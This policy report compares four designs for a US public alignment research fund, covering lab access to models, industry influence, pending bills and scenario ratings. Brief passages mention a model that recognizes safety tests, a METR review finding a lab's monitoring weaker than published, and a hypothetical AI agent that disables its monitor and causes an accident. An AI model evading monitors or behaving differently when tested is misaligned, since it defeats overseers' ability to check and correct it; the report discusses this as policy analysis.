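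Researchers' access to company data can go wrong, as it has at Facebook. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook said their tool broke its privacy rules. A month later it admitted that a dataset it had given to other academics left out about half of its US users. The omission was apparently a mistake, but it ruined some of those academics' work, and they had no independent way to check the data in advance.

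Even well-run cooperation can leave the company in charge. Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with outside academics on studies of the 2020 US election, and the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, an observer invited by the project, judged the research rigorous. But in *Independence by permission* (2023) he concluded that the collaboration should not be a model for later work, partly because the academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed.

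Labs can have good reasons to restrict access, since a highly capable model could help attackers. Voluntary cooperation has also produced valuable public research. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI has had £360 million of public money, and a lab may want its help partly because of its technical skill, so a weaker institute would have less to offer in return.

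To reduce this dependence, a fund can collect credits from competing companies and distribute them itself, through accounts that don't identify the researcher. It can also ask donors for a "safe harbor", a promise not to suspend or sue people who test a model in good faith, as Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed. Finally, it can steer work toward models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that leading open models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is small enough for many alignment questions, but it matters for failures that appear first in the newest models.

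Publicly owned computing would also help. H.R. 8516 would create a national AI research resource and require it to give "a significant percentage" of its computing to projects on safety, security, privacy and related topics. Companies could donate cash and services to the resource. The sentence allowing these donations includes no rule like the bill's rule for prizes, so Congress should add one.

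Only a law can guarantee researchers access to a lab's own models. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a precedent from social media. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study certain risks, provided they are independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but this power is meant for enforcement and would not cover most academic projects.

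The United States has no similar right, and H.R. 8516 wouldn't create one. Its section on CAISI, the government's testing center, states that nothing in it requires a company to share data. A narrow right might be enough for alignment research. The law could require a lab that sells a model to the public to let a fund's approved grantees test the model at cost, under government security rules. Giving grantees access to a model's internal workings would make theft a harder problem, so they would probably have to work at the lab or in a secure government facility.

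### An agenda that suits the product

Some alignment research is also product development. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers trained models on human ratings of their answers. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model more than 100 times as large that lacked this training. The method made models better at following instructions, and it also made ChatGPT a product that people wanted to use.

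Labs can pull an agenda in this direction without a seat on a committee. The Alignment Project told reviewers to consider, as one criterion, how research fits "industry or regulatory needs". The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* suggests that applicants look for ideas in the research lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Neither step is improper, because labs have seen problems that nobody else has, and a safety method that no lab can use won't make any model safer. But an applicant guided by both will probably propose something a lab would like to have.

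The pull of company interests is easier to see in companies' own grant programs. Thinking Machines offers research credits, and the first theme on its list is how to make open models, the kind it sells services for, safer to release, though it welcomes other ideas. Research on that theme is useful to society, but the company needs it too. A public fund that matched those credits with cash would help pay for the company's plans.

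The strongest evidence that company ties go along with a different research agenda comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) found that half of the studies in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, such as past funding or employment, and that most of these ties went undisclosed. Studies with ties were less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. This doesn't show that companies caused the difference, since scientists who are less interested in such features may be more willing to work with a company, but a fund would end up with a skewed agenda either way.

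In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science faculty at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared the companies' methods with the tobacco industry's. Their figures show that company funding is common, but not that it changed anyone's results.

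The simplest remedy is to ask every applicant who else would pay for the work and have agency staff check the answer. A fund could also set aside a fixed share of its money, perhaps a fifth, for questions that labs have a reason to avoid, such as whether their own models can detect when they are being tested. Staff with no ties to labs should choose those questions. Labs could comment on the draft list like anyone else, as long as the fund published their comments and its replies.

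This reserve shouldn't favor research just because labs dislike it. Some of that research will be poor, and some work that improves products will also prevent serious accidents. The fund would still apply its normal quality standard and return to the main competition any money it couldn't spend well.

### Information that labs keep to themselves

A fund can be free of company money and lab employees and still make bad decisions because it doesn't know what labs know. Antidepressant trials show how misleading published results can be. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals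 would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51 percent. Turner and colleagues could find this out because companies had to give the FDA their full results.

Something similar has happened on a small scale in AI. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its review of part of Anthropic's risk report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But Anthropic had shown METR examples that it withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

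This episode shows an information gap, but it isn't an example of capture. Anthropic chose to show METR the examples, and METR was free to publish an unflattering conclusion. Some details of how a monitor fails should stay secret, since they could help someone evade it. But officials at a public fund who had read only the public report might have decided that monitoring was working well and spent the money elsewhere.

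Current proposals would leave labs with much of this control. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under it, a lab would write its own safety framework, report on its compliance and decide what to leave out of the published report. An outside auditor would check the lab against that safety framework, but this wouldn't reveal whether the report was complete. CAISI would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill.

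OpenAI has a fair reason to want companies involved, because the government doesn't yet have the staff or methods to test the newest models alone. Khan replies that the government could acquire both, so joint development is a way to save time. To address incomplete reports, Khan would have labs file a full confidential version with a regulator and let someone other than the lab rule on disputed omissions. A fund's senior staff should be able to read those versions before they set priorities.

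Researchers also need the right to publish what they find. The Alignment Project left this to be decided case by case, and AISI said that projects with venture capital might face extra limits to protect commercial information. A public fund should protect publication more firmly. Its grants could guarantee the right to publish and allow a delay of up to 60 days if a result would help attackers. The fund would hear from the lab before deciding whether the danger was real, and would not delay publication to spare the lab embarrassment or lost sales.

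Grantees could also register their planned tests with the fund before they get access to a model, as drug researchers do with clinical trials. If a team registered ten tests and published seven, readers would know to ask about the other three.

These rights would do little for a researcher who had to sign a lab's standard access contract, which might let the lab approve publications or end access without giving a reason. A professor with one grant can't negotiate with OpenAI or Google, but a fund with 60 projects has a better chance. The fund should therefore agree on a single contract with each lab, covering all its grantees, and publish the terms.

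## Four designs for an alignment fund compared

Suppose the US government had $100 million a year to spend on alignment research, more than twice the roughly $45 million that British and Canadian programs spend by a generous count. Nobody has offered this much, and Kovac reported that the White House science adviser said in July 2026 that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. But bills and proposals in Washington suggest several ways to direct the money. The National Academy of Sciences could run the fund, a center within an agency could run it, or Congress could choose the research topics itself. A fourth design would divide the decisions among all these groups.

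### A fund run by the National Academy of Sciences

H.R. 6402, which Representative Kevin Kiley of California introduced on December 3, 2025, is the closest current proposal to Vannevar Bush's plan. The short bill, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would have the academy set up grants for "safe AI models and safe AI research".

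The academy would first write guiding principles, consulting industry, government, universities and "high-tech stakeholders" and taking public comments. The bill authorizes no money, but within a year of its becoming law, the academy would send two congressional committees a detailed plan, a budget for running the program and a request for grant money. The plan would have to identify areas that need more research and explain how the academy would invite proposals and determine whether grantees had achieved what they promised.

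The bill also doesn't define "safe AI", so the academy would largely decide what the program was for. Of the five decisions involved in directing a fund, the only one Congress would clearly keep is how much to spend in total. The first awards would not come until 28 months after the bill became law if the academy used its full year, Congress took nine months to respond, and the competition lasted seven months, as the Alignment Project's did.

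Truman would probably have objected to H.R. 6402 even more than to the bill he vetoed in 1947. He complained that the 1947 bill let private citizens control public money without answering to the president, but the president would at least have appointed them. H.R. 6402 would put the academy in charge. The academy is a private society whose members elect its leaders, so neither the president nor the Senate would have any say in who ran the program. Many of its members also work for universities that would apply for the grants.

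Congress could answer that it would control the total every year, much as Canada's government does with CIFAR. The academy also has some experience with grants. Its Gulf Research Program is spending $500 million over 30 years from legal settlements after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But that averages only about $17 million a year, and the money doesn't depend on Congress.

H.R. 6402 has made no visible progress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten bills on AI and data centers, but not this one. It will expire with this Congress on January 3, 2027.

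### An agency center

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft to gather comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft, titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, five times the annual amount in H.R. 9363, the narrower bill on CAISI.

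Little of the money would have to go to alignment. The commerce secretary would appoint a director with 27 duties, which range from assessing foreign AI systems to listing occupations that need more training. Only one duty requires the center to conduct research, on the capabilities, risks and assessment of advanced AI. The same $100 million would have to cover new rules requiring large AI companies to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits.

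IFP estimated that a fully equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year, including about $7 million for outside contracts and grants. By that estimate, a budget of $100 million would leave at most $23 million to cover both alignment grants and the new audit system. The draft would let CAISI charge auditors and the largest AI developers fees to recover costs, and spend the fees without another vote in Congress.

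*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a clearer role for alignment. It would expand CAISI into a "CAISI+" that conducts and funds research on alignment and control, tests models and warns the president of emergencies. Between 40 and 60 percent of the staff would work on technical research, including testing. After three years, the Government Accountability Office would review the center's effectiveness and the National Academies would judge its science, which is more outside evaluation than any existing alignment fund gets.

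CAISI+ would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run and another $155 million to $275 million to set up. It would need computers secure enough to protect a company's most valuable model from attacks by foreign governments. On a budget of $100 million a year, setup alone would take all the money for one and a half to almost three years. The memo suggests building in stages and using Energy Department computers in the meantime, which would leave some money for research from the start.

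U.S. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have proposed a more modest center in S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. The center would assess AI systems using only public or volunteered information. NIST's director would set it up and would have to consult a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups at least every three months. The bill's section on the center provides no money.

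The House draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft within a week.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The bill concentrates on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI systems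 (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Neither committee responsible for the bill had acted by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

A newer proposal, a bill announced on September 23 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to pause their most advanced work until the department had written safety rules, and would then need federal approval to release advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The bill deals with regulation, not grants, but the department could require companies to give researchers access to a model before approving it.

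### Topics and sums chosen by Congress

Congress already sets how much each disease gets in the medical research programs that the Army manages. It could divide alignment money by topic in the same way. A spending law might give NSF $40 million for interpretability, $35 million for detecting deception and $25 million for controlling AI agents, and let panels choose the projects under each topic.

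Recent AI bills mostly name broader subjects. H.R. 8516, a U.S. House bill with dozens of AI provisions, includes grants for research on generative AI in health care and an AI research program at the Department of Energy. A Senate bill from February would let NSF's director choose even the subjects, by identifying "grand challenges" in AI, and award prizes for them, according to AIP's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026).

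### A fund that divides the decisions

In the divided design, Congress would pass a permanent law that states the fund's purpose, such as reducing the risk that AI systems act against people's intentions or escape their control. Congress would set the fund's total budget in its yearly spending laws but would not name topics or recipients.

A board of nine people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set priorities. For each topic, the board would publish estimates of the chance of success and the value of that success. Its members could not vote on individual grants, which would remove much of the conflict of interest that troubled Truman, but they could still favor topics that suited their own universities.

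Panels would award $50 million a year to projects whose results are useful on their own. Two program managers with rival theories would each spend $20 million on work whose parts depend on one another. The remaining $10 million would pay for staff and an outside evaluator who reports to Congress. The fund would reserve $18 million, a fifth of its project money, for questions that frontier labs have a reason to avoid. It would set aside two years of funding for each project at the start, and the law would list the only grounds for ending a grant early.

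### How each design copes with four events

Nobody has run these designs side by side, so the ratings in the table are this report's analysis, based on the wording of the proposals and how similar funds have behaved. "Good" means the fund would carry on with little loss, "fair" means it would lose time or some of its projects, and "poor" means it would lose most of the value of the affected work or have no useful response.

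| Design | Hostile administration | Lab withdraws model access | Approach fails in year two | Reviewers mostly from labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy fund | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Agency center | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Topics chosen by Congress | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Divided fund | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |

#### A hostile administration

A president could end alignment research most easily at an agency center. The commerce secretary appoints the director, and the House draft doesn't limit the reasons for dismissal. A new director could then end the research without closing the center by spending the money on other duties, such as studying foreign competitors. The draft would keep the money available until spent, which is some protection against last-minute cuts. But the center's legal basis would expire after three years, and the president could veto a renewal.

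The president couldn't replace the academy's leaders but could try to cut off its money. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, Congress canceled $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit, and the corporation began shutting down the next month. The National Academies also earn much of their income from federal contracts, so an administration could pressure them through those contracts without cutting the alignment program's own funding.

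If Congress named the topics, officials would have a clear legal duty to spend the money on them. But political appointees could still reject individual grants, and money appropriated for one year could expire if the administration delayed long enough.

In the divided fund, the president could dismiss the board or leave its seats empty, and officials could stop making new awards, but projects already under way would continue. If two-year grants had been starting evenly throughout each year, spending would decline steadily from $90 million a year to zero over two years. The fund would pay for $67.5 million of research in the first year and $22.5 million in the second, which would give voters time to elect a new Congress. The projects would be protected only if the courts enforced the limits on ending grants.

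#### A frontier lab withdraws access to its model

Suppose a grantee reports that a lab's newest model recognizes safety tests, and a week later the lab stops giving outside researchers access. None of the four designs rates well in this case, because none gives researchers a legal right to use the model.

The agency center is in the best position, since it tests models itself and companies have some interest in staying on good terms with it. Under the House draft, a developer would also have to tell CAISI within 15 days if it lost control of a model, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. CAISI would therefore still learn about some failures after a lab stopped cooperating. But it would need a company's consent to publish what the company had volunteered, so university researchers might learn nothing.

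The academy would have little to bargain with. Congress could require access, but only by passing another law. In the meantime, NSF would have to keep spending on the named topic, even if the best experiments were no longer possible.

The divided fund could negotiate with each lab on behalf of all its grantees, and its managers could move projects to open models within weeks. To make those moves, they would need computing power that doesn't belong to a lab. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers computing power and data, could supply some of it. Roll Call reported that the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 in June to write the program into law, and that Obernolte warned that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The House also passed a spending bill with $30 million for the program, according to MacKenzie's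 *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*.

#### A research approach fails in year two

Imagine that each fund spends $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month, on one approach to alignment. Three months into the second year, a new result shows that the approach cannot work.

An agency director could stop the work within about a month, at a cost of $2.5 million. H.R. 6402 doesn't mention stopping grants early. If the academy let two-year grants run to the end, it would spend another $22.5 million.

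Congress would be even slower. NSF could cancel individual projects, but it would have to spend the money on the same topic for the remaining nine months of the fiscal year. The next spending law might also be late. After the 2025 government shutdown, a stopgap law held NSF and other science agencies at the previous year's funding, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill*. Congress didn't finish NSF's budget until January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. With a similar delay, NSF would spend $32.5 million on the topic over 13 months.

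Suppose that in the divided fund, managers oversee half of the failed approach and panels oversee the other half. The managers stop their half in a month, but the panels take six months to stop theirs because they have to wait for a review and any appeals. That costs about $9 million.

Abandoning an approach quickly is useful only if it has really failed. A director who expects quick results might wrongly abandon slow theoretical work, and the academy would be the least likely to make that mistake.

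#### Most reviewers come from frontier labs

Suppose 150 people are qualified to judge alignment proposals, but 100 of them work for frontier labs or own shares in them. A $100 million fund could make about 165 grants of the Alignment Project's average size, which at that project's success rate would mean about 2,200 applications. If panels chose every project and each application got three reviews, the 50 independent experts would each have to write about 130 reviews.

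The academy would need to use lab employees or people from outside the field. It could find outsiders more easily than most organizations, because its members include many mathematicians and computer scientists. But H.R. 6402 doesn't require it to recruit them and contains no conflict-of-interest rule. Companies would also help shape the principles behind the grants. Adding a sentence that bars lab employees from voting would probably raise the academy's rating to fair.

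Agency staff could make more of the decisions themselves. Federal law bars them from working on matters that affect shares they own, and that protection wouldn't automatically cover the academy's reviewers. But the law doesn't stop staff from hoping for a job at a lab, and the House draft would have CAISI consider rotations and fellowships that bring in experts from companies.

If Congress named the topics, lab employees on a panel could favor certain projects but couldn't move money to another topic. Companies would instead have a reason to lobby Congress over the list.

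Panels in the divided fund would award only half of the money, which would cut the load to about 65 reviews per independent expert. That is still far too many, so the fund would have to pay researchers from neighboring fields to do most of the reviewing, which would make reviews somewhat less accurate. The House Science Committee voted 35 to 0 to approve H.R. 9334, which would fund fellowships in building and evaluating trustworthy AI. The bill would eventually ease the shortage of reviewers, but new fellows would need years of experience before they could judge proposals.

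#### Breaking the tie

If "fair" is worth one point and "good" two, the agency center and the divided fund tie at four points. Naming topics gets two points, and the academy fund gets one. The agency center would be the better choice for someone worried mainly about failed research, and the divided fund for someone worried about politics.

In these examples, the divided fund responds more slowly to a failed approach than the agency center does, which costs about $6 million more. But under a hostile administration, it preserves up to $90 million of research that the agency center could lose. Even if failed approaches were ten times as common as hostile administrations, the divided fund would lose less overall.

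### The case against dividing the decisions

The most serious objection is that this $90 million comes from committing two years' money at the start and limiting the grounds for ending a grant, and has little to do with the board or with dividing decisions. Congress could put both rules into a law on CAISI. It could also require CAISI to collect outside reviews, keep lab employees from voting and pay for an independent evaluation. A center with those rules might do almost as well as the divided fund on all four tests, with one director in charge instead of a board, two managers and a set of panels.

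CAISI could also start sooner because it already exists. The divided fund would make its first awards 16 months after Congress created it if the president and the Senate took six months to fill its board, the board took three months to set priorities, and the first competition took seven months. That 16-month wait is almost as long as the dangerous period in Gan's model. The timetable may be optimistic, since NSF made its first research grants more than a year and a half after Truman signed the 1950 Act.

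Congress could shorten the wait by letting NSF run the first competition, for the purpose set out in the new law, while the Senate considered the nominees. That would bring the first awards forward to about seven months, if NSF could write a good call for proposals immediately. But agency staff would then set the priorities for the first $100 million, which is supposed to be the board's job.

The divided fund would also take qualified people away from research. It would need nine board members, two managers and 40 panel members, or 51 people in all. If they all came from a field of 150, they would make up about a third of it, and many of them couldn't apply for grants while they served. People from neighboring fields could fill some of the panel seats, but the managers and several of the board members would need to know alignment well.

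Dividing authority among panels, a board, program managers and Congress also makes it hard to assign blame. Suppose an AI agent disables its monitor and causes a serious accident, and the fund had rejected a proposal to study that exact failure. The panel had given the proposal a mediocre score because the topic was low on the board's list. The board had thought a program manager was covering the topic, and the manager had thought it belonged to the panels. Congress had cut the fund's total budget that year. Voters would have no obvious person to hold responsible. With an agency center, they could at least blame the director and the secretary who appointed that director.

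Truman made a similar complaint about layers of part-time boards. The divided fund can address this complaint only if it assigns each decision to one named group and publishes who made it. In this example, the board would be responsible for leaving a gap between the panels and the managers. Publishing this would let Congress find the mistake afterwards, but it wouldn't help the fund notice the gap in time.

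The board would still give the research priorities some protection. At an agency center, the commerce secretary could quietly move all the new money away from long-range theory, or from research that embarrasses a particular company, even if the law limited the ending of existing grants. A board could make that change only by a recorded vote of members whom the Senate had questioned. This protection is modest, because the president could still dismiss the members. The board is probably worth the extra months and people if Congress expects the fund to last ten years. If legislators think most of the danger will come within two or three years, they would do better to add the safeguards to an agency that can start now.
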